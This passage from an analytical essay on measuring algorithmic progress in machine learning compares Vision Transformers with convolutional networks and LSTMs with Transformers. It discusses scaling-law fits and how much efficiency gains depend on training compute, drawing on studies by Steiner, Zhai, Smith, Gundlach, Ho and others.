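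| Network | ImageNet-1k, 300 epochs | ImageNet-21k, 30 epochs (same compute) | ImageNet-21k, 300 epochs (ten times the compute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Ti/16 | 74.6% | 74.2% | 78.2% |
| ViT-S/16 | 80.7% | 80.2% | 83.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | 81.6% | 83.5% | 85.5% |
| ViT-L/16 | 77.2% | 84.5% | 85.6% |

With compute held constant, ten times more images made the two small networks slightly worse and raised ViT-L/16's accuracy by 7.3 points. With the images held constant, ten times more compute raised the small networks' accuracy by 3.5 to 4 points and ViT-L/16's by only 1.1. The last figure is probably too low, because Steiner and colleagues found that their usual way of choosing the best version of a network was unreliable for large ones. A different selection method gave ViT-L/16 87.1% in the longest run. Even so, large networks trained on ImageNet-1k are held back by a shortage of images, and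 more compute helps them little.

Augmentation and regularisation (measures against overfitting, such as dropout) can make up for much of this shortage. With the right settings, Steiner and colleagues' transformers trained on ImageNet-1k did about as well as the same networks trained without these techniques on ImageNet-21k, which is ten times larger. But a network needed about the same compute to reach a given accuracy whether it learned from extra images or from distorted copies of existing ones.

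The benefit of these techniques depends on how much compute each image receives. On ImageNet-1k, almost any combination helped. On ImageNet-21k with 30 epochs, every combination hurt all but the largest networks. With 300 epochs, they helped more networks but still hurt the smaller ones. The gain grows with compute when the number of images is fixed, and can disappear when the number of images grows and compute stays the same.

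These results support Bello and colleagues' caution that improvements in training methods may transfer less well than improvements in network design. In a run with enough images to use each one only once or twice, some of the recipes that improved the retrained ResNets might be useless or even harmful.

Training without extra data also handicaps transformers less than it seemed to in 2020, when Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained ViT-L/16 on ImageNet-1k alone and it reached 76.5%. *ViT-5* (2026) reports 86.0% for its Large network, also trained from scratch on ImageNet-1k, compared with 85.4% for the best earlier Vision Transformer and 85.5% for the best convolutional network. Its recipe is a slightly modified version of DeiT-III's, an earlier recipe for training Vision Transformers without extra data. The training recipe, rather than the transformer design, therefore probably explains part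 of the reversal between ResNets and transformers in the 2020 experiments.

### The largest budgets

The formula for f(C) assumes straight lines, but real learning curves bend at both ends. Zhai and colleagues trained Vision Transformers with between 5 million and 2 billion weights, on 1 million to 3 billion images, using from less than one to more than 10,000 TPU core-days. For the best combinations of size and training time, error followed:

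E = a × (C + d)^(−b) + c

The constant c is the error that remains however much compute the run uses. The constant d flattens the curve at the smallest budgets, because even a trivial classifier gets some answers right. A gain measured near the floor c is as unreliable as one measured near an accuracy ceiling, so the formula for f(C) is useful only in the straight middle section of the curve.

Zhai and colleagues also show why an experiment has to enlarge the network, the dataset and the compute together. Their smallest network, ViT-Ti/16, performed the same whichever dataset they used. In a test that gives the trained network ten labelled photographs per ImageNet category, ViT-L/16's error never fell below 27% after training on 30 million images, but reached 19% with larger datasets. The largest networks still improved when the dataset grew from one to three billion images. ViT-Ti/16 needed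 to process almost 100 times as many images, counting repeats, to match ViT-L/16 in the same test. If a comparison of two methods keeps either network at a fixed size, that network eventually stops improving, and the measured gain changes even if the methods would scale equally well.

Zhai and colleagues trained no convolutional networks. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023) trained NFNets, convolutional networks that appeared at about the same time as the first Vision Transformers, on JFT-4B, a set of about 4 billion labelled images. They used budgets from 400 to 110,000 core-hours on TPU-v4 chips and tuned the learning rate for each training length. As the budget grew, the error measure they tracked during training fell along a straight line on logarithmic scales, as it does for transformers. The best network size and the best number of epochs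 both grew with the budget.

After fine-tuning on ImageNet, the NFNets were about as accurate as published Vision Transformers trained with similar amounts of compute. The table compares the largest runs. Smith and colleagues ran the transformers' code to estimate their TPU-v4 times, and took the TPU-v3 times from the original papers.

| Network | Top-1 accuracy | Thousand core-hours on TPU-v4 | Thousand core-hours on TPU-v3 |
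|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ (convolutional) | 90.3% | 110 | 250 |
| ViT-g/14 | 90.2% | 120 | 210 |
| SoViT-400m/14 | 90.3% | 130 | 230 |
| ViT-G/14 | 90.45% | 280 | over 500 |

The NFNet trains slightly faster than the two transformers with similar accuracy on TPU-v4, and slightly slower on TPU-v3. (The paper gives 250 hours for the NFNet on TPU-v3, which must be a typo for 250,000.) Smith and colleagues had optimised the NFNet for TPU-v4, so differences of 10 to 20% are weak evidence about the methods. ViT-G/14 takes 2.5 times as long to train as the NFNet for an extra 0.15 points of accuracy, but that ratio isn't very informative this close to the error floor.

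These results suggest no difference between convolutional networks and transformers at the largest budgets, but the comparison has weaknesses. The transformers' accuracies come from other papers, whose networks were trained on a different version of JFT with about 3 billion images. Smith and colleagues estimated training times by eye from typical speeds, and measured compute in hours on a particular chip instead of operations.

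The result is consistent with the roughly 2-fold gain that Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured, because they compared transformers with modified ResNets, whose basic design dates from 2015. Smith and colleagues argue that many papers on Vision Transformers compared them with weak convolutional networks. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) supports this argument. Its convolutional networks combine design choices that researchers had already studied separately, and they compete well with hierarchical Vision Transformers, which process an image in stages as convolutional networks do. The size of the transformer's gain therefore depends on which convolutional network serves as the baseline.

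Researchers have recently begun to compare methods by their whole learning curves instead of by single models. *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets* (2025) fits a curve with four constants to each of two systems that learn from images and text, openCLIP and openMaMMUT. It then compares how well they recognise ImageNet categories without training on ImageNet's labels. Again, the larger networks did worse than the smaller ones at low budgets and overtook them only after processing many more images. Repeating this procedure with an enlarged AlexNet and a modern network would provide the second of Christiano's two matches for the 44-fold figure. The oldest design trained on large budgets in these studies so far is the ResNet, so there is no direct test of whether the gains in the three years after AlexNet, particularly GoogLeNet's 4.3-fold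 gain, depend on scale.

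## What the direct tests on language models found

Nobody seems to have enlarged AlexNet and trained it with a modern amount of compute, but researchers have run a similar test on language models, which learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. In the latest version of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues trained an old and a new design at a range of sizes and compared how quickly each improved with more compute.

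Gundlach's team wanted to explain an estimate by Ho and colleagues, who found from models published between 2012 and 2023 that the compute needed to reach a given performance halves about every eight months. The team puts the total gain at 22,000-fold, but the improvements they could identify added up to less than 100-fold for small training runs. Either the estimate is far too high, for instance because of the selection bias that Whitfill described, or most of the gain appears only in large runs.

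### The networks and the measure

The old design is the LSTM (long short-term memory), a leading design for language before 2017. It reads a text one token at a time and updates a memory as it goes, whereas a Transformer compares all the tokens in a stretch of text with each other. Gundlach's team trained three kinds of network:

- a "Modern" Transformer with current components
- a "Retro" Transformer, in which they changed four components back to an early style
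- an LSTM with a single layer

The Transformers had between 1.6 and 29 million weights, and the LSTMs between 1.6 and 20.5 million. For each architecture, the team tried eight learning rates at each of 11 sizes, in short runs with 5% of the usual amount of text. They then fitted a curve to the best rates and used it to set the rate for every full run.

Each network was trained on 40 tokens of web text per weight, so the amount of text grew with the size of the network. This avoids a problem with ImageNet, which has too few images for large networks.

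The team measured loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the network assigned to the token that came next. A loss of 5.3 corresponds to a typical probability of about 1 in 200, and a loss of 4.4 to about 1 in 80. Even a perfect network would have some loss, because text is partly unpredictable. Gundlach and his colleagues put this minimum at 1.9.

### Gains from changing single components

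Gundlach's team swapped one component at a time in a Transformer with 3.6 million weights and measured how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest loss that all versions reached.

| Change | Gain on its own |
|---|---|
| Normalising signals before each block instead of after it | 1.87 |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding of token positions | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU activation function | 1.17 |
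| Simpler normalisation (RMSNorm instead of LayerNorm) | 1.09 |
| Cosine instead of another common learning-rate schedule | under 1.05 |

The separate gains from the changes between the Retro and the Modern Transformer multiply to 3.55, but the measured gain was only 1.33-fold. From the LSTM to the Modern Transformer, the separate gains multiply to 21.7, but the measured gain was 7.9-fold. Almost all of this second shortfall comes from the changes between the two Transformers, because the multiplied and measured figures both imply a gain of about 6-fold for the switch from the LSTM to the Retro Transformer.

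The team compares this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it might perform worse than it did in the Model T. Removing one part from a design built around it overstates how much the part helped when researchers first added it. The gains in vision overlap in a similar way, since the separate factors behind the 44-fold reduction multiply to about 230.

The small-scale figures also depend on the estimation method. Lines fitted through many runs give 1.33 and 7.9, while individual training curves give 2.7 and 5.9.

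### The Transformer's growing advantage

On logarithmic scales, the plot of loss above the floor against compute was nearly a straight line for each kind of network. The exponent was 0.093 for the Modern Transformer, 0.089 for the Retro Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. The Transformers therefore gain more from extra compute than the LSTM. By the formula for curves with different slopes, the Modern Transformer's compute-equivalent gain over the LSTM grows about 1.9-fold each time the LSTM's compute grows tenfold.

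The Modern Transformer needs 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times less to reach 4.4. Gundlach's team extended the trend lines to 2017 compute budgets and estimated a gain of about 77-fold, close to the 60-fold gain that Ho and colleagues attribute to the same transition.

The two Transformers have nearly the same slope, and so do Transformers trained with two different optimisers. The team concludes that these component changes are scale-invariant. If the slight difference in slopes is real, the gain from the component changes would grow about 1.8-fold between 10¹⁶ and 10²² FLOP, which is small compared with the change in the LSTM comparison.

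Earlier studies disagree about whether a network's design changes how fast it improves with compute. According to Gundlach and his colleagues, Droppo and Elibol found in 2021 that Transformers improve faster than LSTMs in speech models, but several other studies found little difference between designs.

### Reconstructing the gain at 2023 budgets

The team then extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, its figure for the training budget of a notable model in 2023, and added two changes it had not tested. One is mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only part of the network. The team took its figure for this change, a 2-fold gain, from other papers.

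The other concerns how to divide additional compute between a bigger network and more text. A 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of it for the network, so that ten times more compute would train a network about 5 times larger on about twice as much text. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues, whose best-known model is Chinchilla, found that both should grow about equally. Gundlach's team used published formulas to calculate the gain, without training networks. By their formula, the gain falls from 2.6-fold at 10¹⁶ FLOP to almost none at 10¹⁹, then rises to 3.7-fold at 1.3 × 10²².

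| Change | Gain at 2023 budgets | Share of the halvings |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer, with the 2020 division of compute | 352 | 72% |
| 2020 to 2022 division of compute | 3.7 | 16% |
| Component changes and mixture of experts | 2.6 | 12% |
| All together | about 3,360 | 100% |

The reconstructed gain of 3,360-fold equals 11.7 halvings of compute, and the two scale-dependent changes account for 10.4 of them, or 88%. The full 22,000-fold gain is 6.5 times as large. The team suggests that better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, small improvements it did not test, or errors in the slopes could explain the difference.

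At about 10¹⁵ FLOP the total gain is much smaller. The 7.9-fold figure rises to about 76-fold with literature estimates for mixture of experts, data and tokens, though the last two are very uncertain. Most of the progress Ho and colleagues measured would then have been unavailable to anyone training small networks.

### How far the extrapolation reaches

The published curves match the reconstruction if the Transformer used 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. To match a Retro Transformer trained with that much compute, an LSTM would need about 1,309 times as much, or 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. By the common rule of about six FLOP per weight per training token, the largest LSTM in the experiment used around 10¹⁷. The comparison therefore extrapolates the LSTM's line by about eight orders of magnitude, further than Hernandez and Brown extrapolated their 25-fold gain. Even the 29-fold figure probably requires slight extrapolation,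 because on the fitted line the LSTM reaches a loss of 4.4 only at about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

Over such a distance, small errors in the slope greatly change the estimated gain. When Gundlach's team varied the difference between the two slopes by 25% in either direction, keeping the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. When they did not fix the loss at any point in the measured range, the gain ranged from 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold. Changing the assumed floor from 1.6 to 2.2 had much less effect.

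The LSTM's slope also comes from a single recipe. The team tested some alternatives: a two-layer LSTM did worse at every size, and dropout raised the loss of a small LSTM from 5.9 to 6.5. But they found very little earlier work on how to scale LSTMs, while researchers spent years learning to scale Transformers. They acknowledge that thoroughly searching for good settings at every size might give LSTMs a steeper curve. Similarly, researchers had long considered SGD, an older optimiser, much worse for Transformers, until a 2025 study nearly closed the gap with better settings.

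The networks were also unusually small. A language model needs a table with an entry for every token in its vocabulary, which here has 50,257 tokens. This table takes up about 19 million of the 20.5 million weights in the largest LSTM, which uses 384 numbers per token, but fewer than half of the weights in the largest Transformer. The two designs therefore grew in different ways, and their slopes might change once the table no longer dominates the LSTM.

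There is therefore good evidence that the Transformer's advantage grew within the measured range, at least over this LSTM. The 3,360-fold total shows that scale dependence could explain most of the missing gain, but its size is very uncertain.

### Progress depends on the baseline

When a gain depends on scale, the measured rate of progress depends on which older method is used for comparison. Gundlach's team illustrates this with a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers that differ only in their compute, which grows every year. Their gain over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, while their gain over ordinary Transformers stays at 2-fold.

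The next table shows how this works, with budgets growing 4.1-fold a year and an invented starting gain of 1,000 over the LSTM.

| Year | Relative compute | Gain over an LSTM | Gain over an ordinary Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 2 |
| 2 | 4.1 | 1,630 | 2 |
| 3 | 17 | 2,660 | 2 |
| 4 | 69 | 4,330 | 2 |

The gain over the LSTM grows only because the compute budgets grow. Someone who looked only at the third column could forecast rapid algorithmic progress, even though that progress would never improve on the current method.

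The 44-fold series does not have this problem, because its accuracy target is fixed and the old method's compute budget is always AlexNet's. For the same reason, it gives the gain at only one compute budget. The problem arises when someone multiplies that gain by the growth in compute, as Hernandez and Brown did.

### Other evidence from language models

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Jack Sanderson and colleagues at the University of Chicago asked whether language models would keep improving if compute stopped growing. They separate compute-dependent advances, which help mainly in large runs, from compute-independent ones. They count the Transformer as compute-dependent and use the translation results in the paper that introduced it to estimate its gain at 20- to 50-fold.

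They also trained networks with about 50 million and 110 million weights for 50,000 steps each. Multi-query attention and sparse attention use fewer computing resources to compare tokens, and FlashAttention speeds up the comparison on graphics processors without changing its result.

| Change | Gain at 50 million weights | Gain at 110 million weights |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
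| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Layer normalisation, rotary encoding and FlashAttention together | 3.48 | 1.80 |

Sanderson and his colleagues see this as support for their classification, because the first two changes hurt the small network but hardly affected the larger one, while the others helped at both sizes. But the combined gain from the supposedly compute-independent changes halved, so their compute-equivalent gain was not constant across scales.

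Every gain in the table moved closer to 1 in the larger network, which may be an effect of the short runs. With rotary encoding, the lead in loss doubled from 0.07 to 0.14, yet the gain in compute fell. The larger network's loss was probably still falling quickly after 50,000 steps, so a bigger lead in loss was worth fewer steps. Sparse attention reached a lower loss than the baseline in the larger network, so its gain should be at least 1 by the team's definition, but the reported gain is 0.96. Two network sizes and short runs are not enough to show which changes depend on scale.

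Data from published models can't settle the question either. Ho and colleagues tried versions of their formula in which the slopes differ between designs or change over time. These explained 88% to 91% of the variation in models held out from the fit, compared with 91% for the version they chose, so their data are compatible with both scale-invariant and scale-dependent progress.

A later study led by Ho, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 tests of language models into one capability score and estimated that the compute needed for a given score falls about 6-fold a year. The estimate assumes that each doubling of compute raises capability by the same amount, whatever the year. Ho and his co-authors say the requirement might fall faster at 10²⁵ FLOP than at 10²¹, but they lack the data to check. They estimated the capability gained per doubling from three generations of Meta's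 LLaMA models. Using the value from two of the generations gives a 4- or 5-fold fall in compute requirements a year, and using the value from the third gives a 20-fold fall.

### How growing budgets steer research

Tom Cunningham and colleagues, who suggest in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (September 2026) that growing budgets led researchers to methods suited to large runs, also describe what scale dependence could mean for future progress. Models of AI progress usually treat capability as algorithmic efficiency multiplied by training compute, A × T. Cunningham and his colleagues contrast this with an extreme alternative:

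capability = min(A, T) × T

In this extreme case, better algorithms help only as long as there is enough compute to use them. If A and T are both 100, capability is 10,000. Raising A to 1,000 changes nothing, because min(A, T) is still 100, but raising both to 1,000 gives a capability of 1,000,000.

They think Gundlach's results conclusively rule out the usual formula, which is a stronger claim than such a long extrapolation can support. But if growing budgets shaped the methods, progress could still continue under a fixed budget. The LSTM experiments can't test this, because they compare methods developed while budgets were growing.

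A footnote by Cunningham and his colleagues suggests that small-scale progress can be fast. They report that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match the loss of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Like the AlexNet measurement, this one uses a fixed, fairly old target, but the halving time is shorter, at about nine months. The figure is for time, so it may include faster software, and they do not break it down. If it mostly reflects savings in operations, it is hard to reconcile with the claim that small runs gained little.

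Most of the records in the 44-fold series belong to networks for phones. If budgets influence what researchers develop, that series could contain gains that shrink with scale, while the language series contains gains that grow.

### Comparison with the 44-fold figure

The small language runs used about as much compute as the vision runs behind the 44-fold figure. On the curves from Gundlach's team, the Modern Transformer's gain over the LSTM is a little over 20-fold at AlexNet's budget of 5.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. This is the same order of magnitude as the vision gain, but the two numbers measure different things. The language curves use the best result at each budget, while the vision figure includes AlexNet's slow last epochs. The language figure also leaves out improvements in data and tokens.

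The warning about measuring at a single budget does apply to images, because it follows from the arithmetic of learning curves. If Gundlach's team had tested only one easy target, they would have found a 7.9-fold gain without learning that the gain grows. Hernandez and Brown's measurement at AlexNet's accuracy has the same limitation.

The rate of growth does not carry over to image classifiers. If the gain from better classifiers also grew 1.9-fold with each tenfold increase in compute, the 25-fold gain of 2018 would be about 2,000-fold for the largest runs of that year. The vision experiments do not support such an increase, since the Vision Transformer's gain over ResNets stayed near 2-fold as compute grew and the gain from hybrids disappeared.

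Replacing an LSTM with a Transformer is also a different kind of change from replacing AlexNet with EfficientNet-b0, because it alters how a network connects distant parts of its input, while both image networks are convolutional. The component changes in language models, which gave nearly the same gain at every scale, look more like the changes behind the 44-fold figure. But Gundlach's team compared two forms of normalisation, whereas AlexNet had no batch normalisation, and they tested nothing like depthwise convolutions. The language networks also always had fresh text to learn from, while a larger AlexNet trained on 1.28 million images would soon have begun to overfit.
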